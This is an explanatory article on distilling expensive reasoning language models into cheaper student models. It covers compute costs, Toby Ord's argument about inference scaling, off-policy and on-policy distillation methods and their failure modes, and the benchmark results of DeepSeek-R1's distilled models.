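# Distilling reasoning models into cheaper models

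## Why the first capable systems may be expensive to run

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, or the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next piece of text. One use is making cheaper versions of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain of thought helps with hard problems in mathematics and programming but makes each answer expensive. If a student can keep the ability without most of the expense, the price of the first system that can do a task is a poor guide to what the task will cost a year or two later.

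### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. To produce each token, the model performs a long series of multiplications and additions with those numbers. Researchers call this arithmetic "compute" and measure it by counting individual operations.

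The counting rules are simple enough to apply by hand. When a model generates text, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains in an appendix. That gives the inference compute, the arithmetic spent each time a model generates output, whether for a user or to make training data:

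inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

The word "active" is there because some models use only part of their parameters for any one token. Training costs more per token, since the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward one, so *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) arrives at six operations per parameter:

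training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Both rules leave out most of the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. This was typically under 10% of the total for GPT-3 and its contemporaries. A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, so the inference rule somewhat underestimates the computation it uses.

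### Reasoning models and their scores

Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these stages on a small scale with chess. Pretraining first teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same kind of prediction on chosen examples, such as worked solutions. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and a program scores each one. Training then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the chess experiments, the score was 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise.

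*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an experiment in which a model wrote 16 attempts at each training question in mathematics, coding or logic. Simple rules scored the final answer and the layout but did not constrain the reasoning. As training went on, the reasoning traces (the full text of the model's intermediate thinking) grew steadily longer, and the model checked earlier steps and switched between approaches more often. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

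AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. The percentages are pass@1 scores, the share of single attempts that reach the right answer, which researchers estimate by averaging over many attempts. Averaging matters a lot because the contest has only thirty problems. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 25 runs of one of DeepSeek's smaller models on the same contest, with scores ranging from 56.7% to 80.0% and averaging about 70%, so a five-point gap between two models that were each run once is close to meaningless.

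DeepSeek also had its model answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score from 77.9% to 86.7%. This is a simple case of amplification, which means getting better results from a fixed model by using more inference compute on each problem. The gain required 16 times the computation, and each new problem would need another 16 attempts.

### Paying once and paying at every use

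A calculation shows why that repetition matters. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, gives round numbers for a model of GPT-4's generation: a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. By the two rules above, training takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations and each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵.

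Suppose a developer can get the same improvement in a model either by letting it write ten times as much before answering or by training it on ten times as much text.

| | Training (once) | Each answer | Total after a million answers | Total after a trillion answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Ten times the thinking | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |
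| Ten times the training text | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |

For a million answers, longer thinking costs a tenth as much in total as the extra training would. For a trillion answers, it costs nearly eight times as much. The two options break even at 30 billion answers. In practice, a developer with ten times the training compute would normally also make the model about three times larger, which makes each answer more expensive and moves the break-even point to roughly 40 billion. Popular products do operate on that scale. Ord's understanding is that commercial frontier systems usually use more compute in deployment than in training.

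The assumption of equal improvement favors longer thinking and will not hold for every task, but the qualitative result does not depend on it. The developer pays for training compute once and can spread that cost over all users, but must pay for inference compute on every answer, however many users there are.

### Ord's claim about the first human-level systems

Ord argues that if progress had continued through larger pretraining runs alone, the first human-level systems might well have cost much less than human labour. The chips that trained the model could have run a vast number of copies as soon as training ended (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated millions), and the profits would have paid for more chips to run more copies. If progress instead comes from longer thinking at deployment, each tenfold increase in inference can raise the running cost by up to ten times. With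 a hundredfold increase, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Human-level systems could then initially cost more than the people who do the same work.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Ord supposed that transformative AI needs 10,000 times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and that developers get the equivalent gain from inference instead. A system on course to cost $1 an hour might then cost $10,000 an hour. This assumes that the running cost rises tenfold for each tenfold increase in pretraining that inference replaces. Ord's rule of thumb gives roughly the same rate. Replacing a tenfold increase takes about 27 times the inference, but the better-trained model would have been about three times as large and as costly to run, so the net increase in cost is eight- or ninefold.

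"Human-level" is a vague term for systems that far outdo people at some tasks and fail at others. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) suggests asking, for each job, whether the first systems that do it better than people will cost more or less than the wages for it. He adds that the gains from extra inference often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so existing models may be unable to do some jobs at any price.

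Ord's suggestion that human-level AI could be expensive to run depends on larger pretraining runs continuing to disappoint. He made it in early 2025, when the press reported that leading companies were disappointed by runs larger than GPT-4's. Late that year, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he looked for signs of high running costs in a chart from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. He divided the cost of a task at the edge of a model's ability by the number of hours a person would need for it. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete half the time, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. At its most economical, o3 cost $40 an hour, and two models from other companies cost 40 cents.

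The $350 figure is probably too high. Ord warns that the OpenAI prices in the chart were estimates based on an older and costlier model. The method also inflates the hourly rate by dividing a budget large enough for a model's longest successes by the length of a middling task. Even allowing for both problems, one model can be far cheaper than an engineer on short tasks and come much closer to the engineer's price, or exceed it, at the limit of what it can do.

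More recent evidence shows a similar pattern. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people make more progress per dollar than an AI agent, and estimated it using a public contest to shorten the training time of a small language model. An improvement of 1% cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents, which included models released in 2026, had horizons between zero and $3,000. For work of this kind, whether AI costs more than human labour therefore depends on how much of the work the buyer wants done. Most of the agents' spending went on running experiments rather than generating tokens, so cheaper tokens alone would not have lowered the bill much.

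### The affordability argument

It is still unclear how long a high price would last. Ord expects prices to fall in steps after an expensive launch, with new groups of buyers at each step, until they reach a floor that is not yet known. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord from a research group that tracks trends in AI, accepts that the cost per use is real but doubts that it will persist. One of its main reasons is that once a frontier model can produce good reasoning traces, developers can use distillation to train smaller models to imitate them.

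Spelled out in full, the argument that distillation will make costly abilities affordable, and soon enough to matter, rests on five premises.

1. A costly system can do the task, and someone can pick out its good outputs. In mathematics and programming this is often easy, because a developer can check the answer or run the code and discard whatever fails. An essay or a business plan has no such test. Ord suggests that developers could spend extra inference on several rounds of editing and grading, which helps only as far as the grading is sound.

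2. A cheaper model trained on those outputs keeps enough of the ability. What counts as enough depends on the work that the buyer has in mind, and a contest score may be a bad proxy for it. Epoch AI concedes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to look disproportionately good on benchmarks. It also thinks there is probably a size below which no amount of distillation yields a strong general-purpose agent.

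3. The cheaper model costs less per solved task once the bill includes making the data and training on it. Cost per solved task is the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed, so a student that costs a tenth as much per attempt but succeeds a twentieth as often is twice as expensive as its teacher. The data need not be a large item. With Ord's round numbers, a million traces of ten thousand tokens each take 2 × 10²² operations, about one three-thousandth of what it took to train the teacher. If only one trace in a hundred is good enough to keep, the same million takes a hundred times as much.

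4. The process can be repeated, so that inference compute keeps turning into lasting ability. A developer would amplify the new model with more thinking, distil the result, and go round again. If this fails, distillation still makes existing abilities cheaper, but it does nothing to raise the ceiling. Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained in this way. As of October 2025 he had not seen any laboratory make the cycle work for language models, and he took that as a reason for caution.

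5. All this happens quickly compared with the forecasts it is meant to change. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, from all causes together. At that pace Ord's hypothetical $10,000-an-hour system would undercut a $120-an-hour engineer after two to three years, provided that prices did not hit his floor first. A forecast that looks twenty years ahead can ignore such a delay. For one that expects human-level AI within three years, it could double the wait for an affordable system.

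## How one model is trained on another's reasoning

Whether a cheap model (the student) can keep the ability of an expensive one (the teacher) depends partly on the training method. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Developers often start with off-policy distillation and then switch to on-policy, which works badly if the student starts out too unlike the teacher.

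### From matching probabilities to matching text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and others. Their networks sorted images or sounds into classes by giving each class a probability. They saw that the probabilities of the wrong classes are useful too. A network that recognises a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". A student that learns to match all the teacher's probabilities therefore learns something about which things resemble each other, which it couldn't learn from an ordinary label.

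"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, the smaller network was trained this way without seeing any 3s. After the researchers corrected its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

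Text is harder, because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length and no student can match the probability of every one. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, avoided this problem in machine translation by training the student on the teacher's output. They had the teacher translate the training sentences, kept the most probable translation that a search could find, and trained the student on the results as if they were ordinary data. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. Training on reasoning traces works in much the same way. It needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can obtain that text can use the method, even if the teacher's owner keeps the probabilities private.

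Distillation is one of several ways to make a model cheaper. Pruning sets the least important parameters to zero, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Both shrink an existing network, whereas distillation trains a second one, which can have a different size and design. The methods work well together. Kim and Rush pruned a distilled student until it had 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher, with a loss of 0.4 points on BLEU, a standard translation score. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, but it can reinforce a better way of solving a problem only after the model has produced it in its own attempts.

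### Off-policy distillation

The teacher model generates one or more reasoning traces for each problem in a large collection. A program checks each trace's final answer against the known answer and discards the traces with wrong answers, a step called rejection sampling. The student model is then trained on the remaining traces with supervised fine-tuning.

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, so developers often filter for more than correctness. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists its filters in unusual detail. The Qwen team first dropped problems whose answers were hard to check and those that an older model could solve without a chain of thought. A reasoning model called QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining problem. The team removed responses with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork,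 a summary that contradicted the thinking, or an inappropriate mixture of languages. It used the filtered responses to start training its largest models, so even they began by imitating another model's reasoning.

For a single trace, the quantity that training tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss:

off-policy loss = − Σₜ log S(yₜ | cₜ), where the teacher wrote y

Here y is the trace and yₜ is the token at position t. The context cₜ is the problem plus every token before that position, and S(yₜ | cₜ) is the probability the student gives to yₜ given cₜ. Σₜ sums over all positions, and the logarithm is natural. A position adds nothing to the loss if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 1, and adds more the lower that probability was. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average loss over all the traces.

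If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from all the possible tokens at each position instead of only the one that the teacher wrote. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, show, the loss is then a constant plus the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

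forward KL = Σₐ T(a | c) × log [T(a | c) / S(a | c)]

T is the teacher's probability, and the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Training on enough text sampled from the teacher leads to the same target on average. With rejection sampling, the target shifts a little because the student imitates only the traces in which the teacher was right.

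### On-policy distillation

Here the student attempts the problem. The teacher then reads the attempt and works out how probable it would have found each token, given everything the student had written up to that point. The loss compares the two models' probabilities:

on-policy loss = Σₜ [log S(yₜ | cₜ) − log T(yₜ | cₜ)], where the student wrote y

At each position, the average of the bracket over the tokens the student might write is the reverse KL divergence, whose formula is the forward one with S and T exchanged. In practice, a developer flips the sign of the bracket and uses it as a score. If the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, the score is positive and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gave it a lower probability, training makes it less likely. The usual version scores each token by itself, ignoring its effect on later tokens. Fu,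 Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that this biases the training but makes it much less noisy, because the worst-case variance grows with the square of the number of tokens in the attempt instead of the fourth power.

To compare the two methods, suppose the next token in a solution can only be "wait", "so" or "hence".

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Off-policy loss if the teacher wrote it | On-policy score if the student wrote it |
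|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.30 | +1.79 |
| so | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.85 |
| hence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | −0.69 |

The off-policy loss for "wait" is −log 0.1, or 2.30. Weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, the average loss is 1.65. Of this, 0.90 comes from the teacher's unpredictability, which no student can remove, and the other 0.75 is the forward KL. The on-policy score for "wait" is log 0.6 − log 0.1, or +1.79. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the average score is −0.55. The reverse KL is the negative of this average, or 0.55.

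Under off-policy distillation, the student trains on the teacher's traces. Six in ten of these contain "wait" at this point, and each of those strongly raises the student's probability of "wait". Under on-policy distillation, the student usually writes "so" and receives a negative score, which lowers the probability of "so" but does not indicate a better choice. The other tokens gain according to how likely they already were, which means "hence" gains more than "wait", although the teacher gives "hence" the lowest probability of the three. The correction comes from the one attempt in ten in which the student happens to write "wait" and receives a score of +1.79. If the student's probability of "wait" were one in a million, this would almost never happen, whereas a single teacher trace containing "wait" would produce a loss of 13.8. This is the main reason for starting with off-policy distillation.

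Whether the student or the teacher writes the text is a separate choice from which divergence to use. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried several combinations with small models. Forward KL makes the student cover everything that the teacher might write. A student too small to do this accurately gives probability to text that the teacher would never produce. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on some of the teacher's likely choices, which often improves quality but makes the outputs less varied. The best divergence differed from task to task. Having the student write the text helped more consistently. Averaged over student sizes, it improved results on translation, summarisation and arithmetic by 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the older methods did.

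### Why it matters who writes the text

A student trained only on its teacher's traces learns to continue only from text the teacher wrote. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it must continue from a context unlike any in its training data. Another mistake is then more likely, and the text can drift further from what the teacher would write. This risk grows with the length of the trace. If a student makes one such mistake per 10,000 tokens on average, about 10% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one, compared with about 86% of its 20,000-token traces.

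Song and Zheng describe a worst-case result from robotics and control. If a learner departs from its expert with a small probability ε at each step, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to ε × T², because an early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. Reasoning models can do better than this because their traces often include checks and corrections, which a student can learn to make. But the student practises on the teacher's mistakes, which may differ from its own. On-policy distillation gives the student guidance at the points it reaches itself, provided the teacher can still judge what to do there.

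*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example of a large model scoring a small model's reasoning. A small Qwen model had to work out how many whole ice cubes would be in a frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. A much larger Qwen model gave the worst scores to tokens that began the phrases where the reasoning went wrong. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

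A program that marks only the final answer would have rejected the attempt without showing where the error lay. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, and only about 0.08 bits if the student succeeds one time in a hundred. The information in per-token scores can grow with the length of the attempt, although many of the scores are close to zero because the student and teacher already agree. Per-token scores also need no answer key, so a developer can use them on work that a program cannot mark. In that case the student learns to write what the teacher finds likely, whether or not it is right.

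### How much training the scores save

The Qwen team directly compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both runs started from an eight-billion-parameter student that had already gone through off-policy distillation, and both used only mathematics and programming problems. LiveCodeBench in the table is a set of programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | Added GPU hours |
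|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| With reinforcement learning added | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation added instead | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation produced the better student with a tenth of the computing time. The AIME scores average 64 attempts at each problem, so chance explains little of the seven-point gap. But the comparison assumes that a trained teacher is already available, and the Qwen team had used reinforcement learning to make its larger models. A laboratory without a strong teacher would have to train one first or use someone else's.

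The Qwen report also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. The share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% after distillation, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. That is a rise from 27 to 28 of the contest's thirty problems, and the gain on the 2025 contest was also one problem. This is thin evidence for a wider range, and much weaker than the evidence for higher accuracy on a single attempt.

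To reproduce the result, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned the base version of the same Qwen model on 400,000 problems with traces by QwQ-32B, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 training steps, with four attempts at each of some 77,000 problems. Extrapolating from its earlier results, the lab estimated that off-policy distillation would need about two million problems to reach the same score. It estimated that this would take nine times as much additional computation as on-policy distillation if the teacher's traces were already available, and about 30 times as much if the developer had to generate them.

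Both figures depend on an extrapolation that the lab did not test by training on all two million problems. They also leave out the computation for the first 400,000 problems, which both routes require. Adding it to each side, using the lab's own numbers, reduces the saving in computation from the base model onward to about 3.4-fold if the traces are already supplied and 4.4-fold if the developer has to generate them. The lab's estimate is more cautious in one respect, because it counted the computation of a teacher four times as large as the one actually used, the finished eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Since the actual teacher and student were the same size, the experiment shows how little computation is needed to transfer the effects of later training from one model to another, but does not test whether a small model can absorb what a large one knows.

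A second experiment compared the computation needed to find a skill with the computation needed to copy it. The lab trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The student caught up in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Because it could also use shorter attempts and smaller batches, it needed 50 to 100 times less computation overall. In another run, the lab used just one mathematics problem, with 5,120 attempts at it, and the student still came close to the teacher's AIME score.

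The lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, whereas distillation teaches only the strategy that the search found. The result with a single problem fits this, since one problem cannot teach much new mathematics. If the explanation is right, the first laboratory to find a strategy has to do the search, and later copies avoid most of that computation. But the teacher and student here shared a base model, which is close to the easiest case, so the 50- to 100-fold saving should not be expected of an unrelated student.

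*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) also compares distillation with reinforcement learning. A variant of on-policy distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25%. On a set of logic puzzles, however, ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed partway through training and never fully caught up with the teacher.

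### When a good teacher does not help

Several groups investigated such failures in 2026. Fu and colleagues distilled one seven-billion-parameter model into another and found that the student could get stuck repeating the same text and still get high scores from the teacher. Once a passage has repeated several times, another repetition is the most likely continuation, so the teacher gives each repeated token a high probability even though the attempt as a whole is worthless.

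Part of the trouble was simply that the two models divided some text into tokens differently, including the marker that opens the thinking section, so training penalised the student for producing the same text with different tokens. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 28.2% to 36.4%, and ignoring the problem tokens raised it to 40.7%. The researchers' main proposal, comparing the models on several of the teacher's likely tokens at each position instead of one, reached 41.7%. Ignoring the problem tokens therefore gave most of the improvement over ordinary distillation that this method did. The teacher scored 56.0%, so every version closed less than half of the gap between the student's original score and the teacher's.

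A higher-scoring teacher does not always improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning, using its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. A seven-billion-parameter teacher from the same family made the student worse in nearly the same way, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. On the student's text, the two teachers evidently gave high probability to much the same tokens, so the larger one's better benchmark score did not help.

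Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher's text must be close enough in style to the student's and must contain something the student's training has not already covered. Teachers that had gone through extra reinforcement learning produced much larger gains than teachers with only the same training as the student. In successful runs, the overlap between the two models' most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it barely changed. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text beforehand made some failed combinations work, as did using problems from the teacher's own training. A developer may need several tries to find a combination that works, and the cost of one successful run does not include the failed attempts.

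Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, traced the problem to tokens that are likely under the teacher but that the student almost never writes, like "wait" at one in a million in the example above. Such mismatches also disturb training at other positions, because all positions share the same parameters. In one batch, a single end-of-text token, to which the teacher gave about one six-billionth of the probability the student did, accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 positions had on one another. Training on such a token makes the student less likely to stop where it used to without teaching it what to write instead, and the text runs on into repetition. Switching to the forward KL at badly matched positions raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 in programming.

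Length is a more serious concern for anyone distilling agents that work for hours. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable further into an attempt, and that instability began in the later tokens and spread to earlier ones. Fu and colleagues also found that the gaps between teacher and student widened later in the text. On-policy distillation is meant to correct drift, but after enough drift the teacher too is scoring text unlike anything it would write.

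### Making it cheaper, and the models that use it

The teacher normally has to stay loaded on its own chips throughout training to score each new attempt. Wu, Han and Cai (2026) removed this requirement in *Lightning OPD*. They collected one attempt per problem from the student after its off-policy stage, had the teacher score them all once, and reused the stored scores throughout training. This is only approximately on-policy, since the student changes while the attempts stay the same, but it works because the student stays close to its starting point.

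An eight-billion-parameter student reached 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU hours, compared with 68.5% in 120 hours for the standard method. Collecting the attempts took ten of the 30 hours, scoring them took four and training took 16. The total excludes an earlier off-policy stage that had already brought the student to 63.7%, so the 30 hours added about six points. The Qwen team's 1,800 hours added 19 points from a lower start, so the two figures do not imply that the same result takes one-sixtieth of the GPU time.

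The shortcut requires the same model to write the traces for the off-policy stage and do the scoring. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to write the traces and QwQ-32B to score, the AIME result fell by 6.8 points with the shortcut and by 3.7 points with the standard method. Thinking Machines Lab used two different teachers in its mathematics experiment, so its result may understate what the method can do.

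Companies already use on-policy distillation to make models they release. The Qwen team used off-policy and then on-policy distillation for six of its smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same sequence for small models that handle images as well as text. Li and colleagues also list Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5 among the models that use on-policy distillation, and Zhang and colleagues add DeepSeek-V4. The method can also help a model recover an ability it lost in fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on company documents, which lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%, then used the original version as a teacher to raise the score to 83%. DeepSeek, by contrast, trained its earlier R1 students with off-policy distillation alone.

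## The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models that it had trained on reasoning traces. It built these from existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* states that reinforcement learning could have improved the smaller models substantially, but the company wanted to show what distillation could do by itself.

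### The data and the scores

The training set held 804,745 examples, which DeepSeek loosely describes as generated with R1. About 600,000 were reasoning traces, nearly all in mathematics and programming, generated by an intermediate version of R1 that had completed the first of two rounds of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used rejection sampling to keep only the correct traces. Where fixed rules could not mark an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar work, and DeepSeek reused some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

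The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the programming examples about 7,400. The set contained 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. DeepSeek trained each student for two or three passes over the set.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024, single attempt | AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 9.3% | 13.4% |
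| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.3 Instruct | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| R1 (671 billion) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8% | 86.7% |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model included for comparison, answers without a long chain of thought. Even the smallest student scored three times as high. Among the Qwen students, scores rose steeply up to 14 billion parameters and slowly after that. The starting model also mattered, since the largest Llama student did no better than a Qwen student a fifth of its size. The two smallest Qwen students had an advantage because Alibaba had already specialised their base models for mathematics. A general-purpose model of 1.5 billion parameters would probably have done worse.

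The table makes the loss from distillation look larger than it was. Part of R1's 79.8% comes from a second round of reinforcement learning, which the students did not receive. The intermediate version that generated the traces scored 74.0%, 1.4 points above the 32-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1's own base model on the same 800,000 examples, and the result scored 78.1% before the second round. With the same data, going from 32 to 671 billion parameters therefore added between five and six points on this contest.

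DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem, but the scores still depend partly on which thirty problems were in the contest. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the order of the three largest students means very little. Later measurements are close to the published scores. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) re-measured the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter students and came within three points of the published figures. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 54.6% for a model it labels R1-7B, averaged over 256 attempts per problem.

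It is harder to rule out that the students had seen the problems before. DeepSeek filtered its own data for overlap with the tests and took its mathematics training problems from contests before 2023, but it could not control what Alibaba and Meta used for pretraining. The 2025 contest is a better test because it took place after R1's training ended. R1 scored 75% on it, about five points lower than on the 2024 contest. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the seven-billion-parameter student on both contests, and its score fell much further, from 51.3% to 38.0%.

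Part of that fall probably reflects harder problems. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a later Qwen model with four billion parameters scores 62.5% on the 2024 contest, 45.8% on 2025 and 55.0% on 2026. The model does better on the 2026 problems than on the 2025 ones, even though it is least likely to have seen the 2026 problems. In DeepSeek's test on the 2025 contest, GPT-4o solved only 2 of 15 problems. Memorised answers may have inflated the students' 2024 scores somewhat, but they cannot explain most of the improvement.

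### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether reinforcement learning could replace distillation for a small model. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. This model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version of the same base, a difference of nearly eight of the thirty problems. The distilled model also scored higher on the other three benchmarks in the comparison, including LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%).

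Reinforcement learning produced a worse model than distillation and probably also used more compute, counting only the work done on the 32-billion-parameter model. Each step involved 512 attempts, or more than five million over the run, and the model had to generate each one before training on it. The distilled student only trained on 800,000 existing examples, two or three times each. As in the Qwen team's comparison, that count leaves out the compute used to make the teacher, here a model about twenty times larger.

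DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe was also not the best available for a model of this size. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that other groups had made from the same Qwen base by reinforcement learning alone. The best of them, DAPO-32B, reached 50.6% on AIME 2024, a few points above DeepSeek's attempt but 22 points below DeepSeek's distilled model. The other two reached 41.9% and 27.3%.

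Reinforcement learning has had mixed results on still smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the responses became repetitive as they grew longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose a base model that predated the first reasoning models, so the improvement could not have come from reasoning traces in the pretraining data. Its score is still far below the 55.5% of the 7-billion-parameter distilled student, although that student had a newer base.

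Reinforcement learning can still improve a small model that has already been distilled from a teacher. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* reports that DeepScaleR, a version of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with further reinforcement learning, scores 43.1% on AIME 2024 by its developers' measurements, up from 28.8%.

The comparison at 32 billion parameters shows only what to do with a small model once a much stronger one exists. It is not evidence that distillation can produce the stronger model. DeepSeek likewise suggests that AI may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning to surpass human ability.

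### A thousand examples or a million

Far fewer than 800,000 examples were enough for most of the gain. Hu and colleagues collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had R1 write one response to each, and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the responses. They kept every response, even though R1 got about 15% of the problems wrong. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs, while reinforcement learning on a model of this size typically takes more than 48 hours on at least 64.

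Since DeepSeek's own student had the same base and nearly the same teacher, the results line up reasonably well:

| Training given to Qwen2.5-32B | Amount of data | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO-32B) | 17,000 problems | 50.6% |
| Distillation (Hu and colleagues) | 920 traces | 61.2% |
| Distillation (DeepSeek) | 804,745 examples | 72.6% |

The first 920 traces produced about 80% of the improvement that DeepSeek got from nearly 900 times as many. The comparison favors the small set, because all 920 problems came from earlier years of the contest used as the test, whereas DeepSeek's data also covered programming, writing and other tasks. Still, it is hard to attribute a 44-point improvement from 920 examples to learning mathematics.

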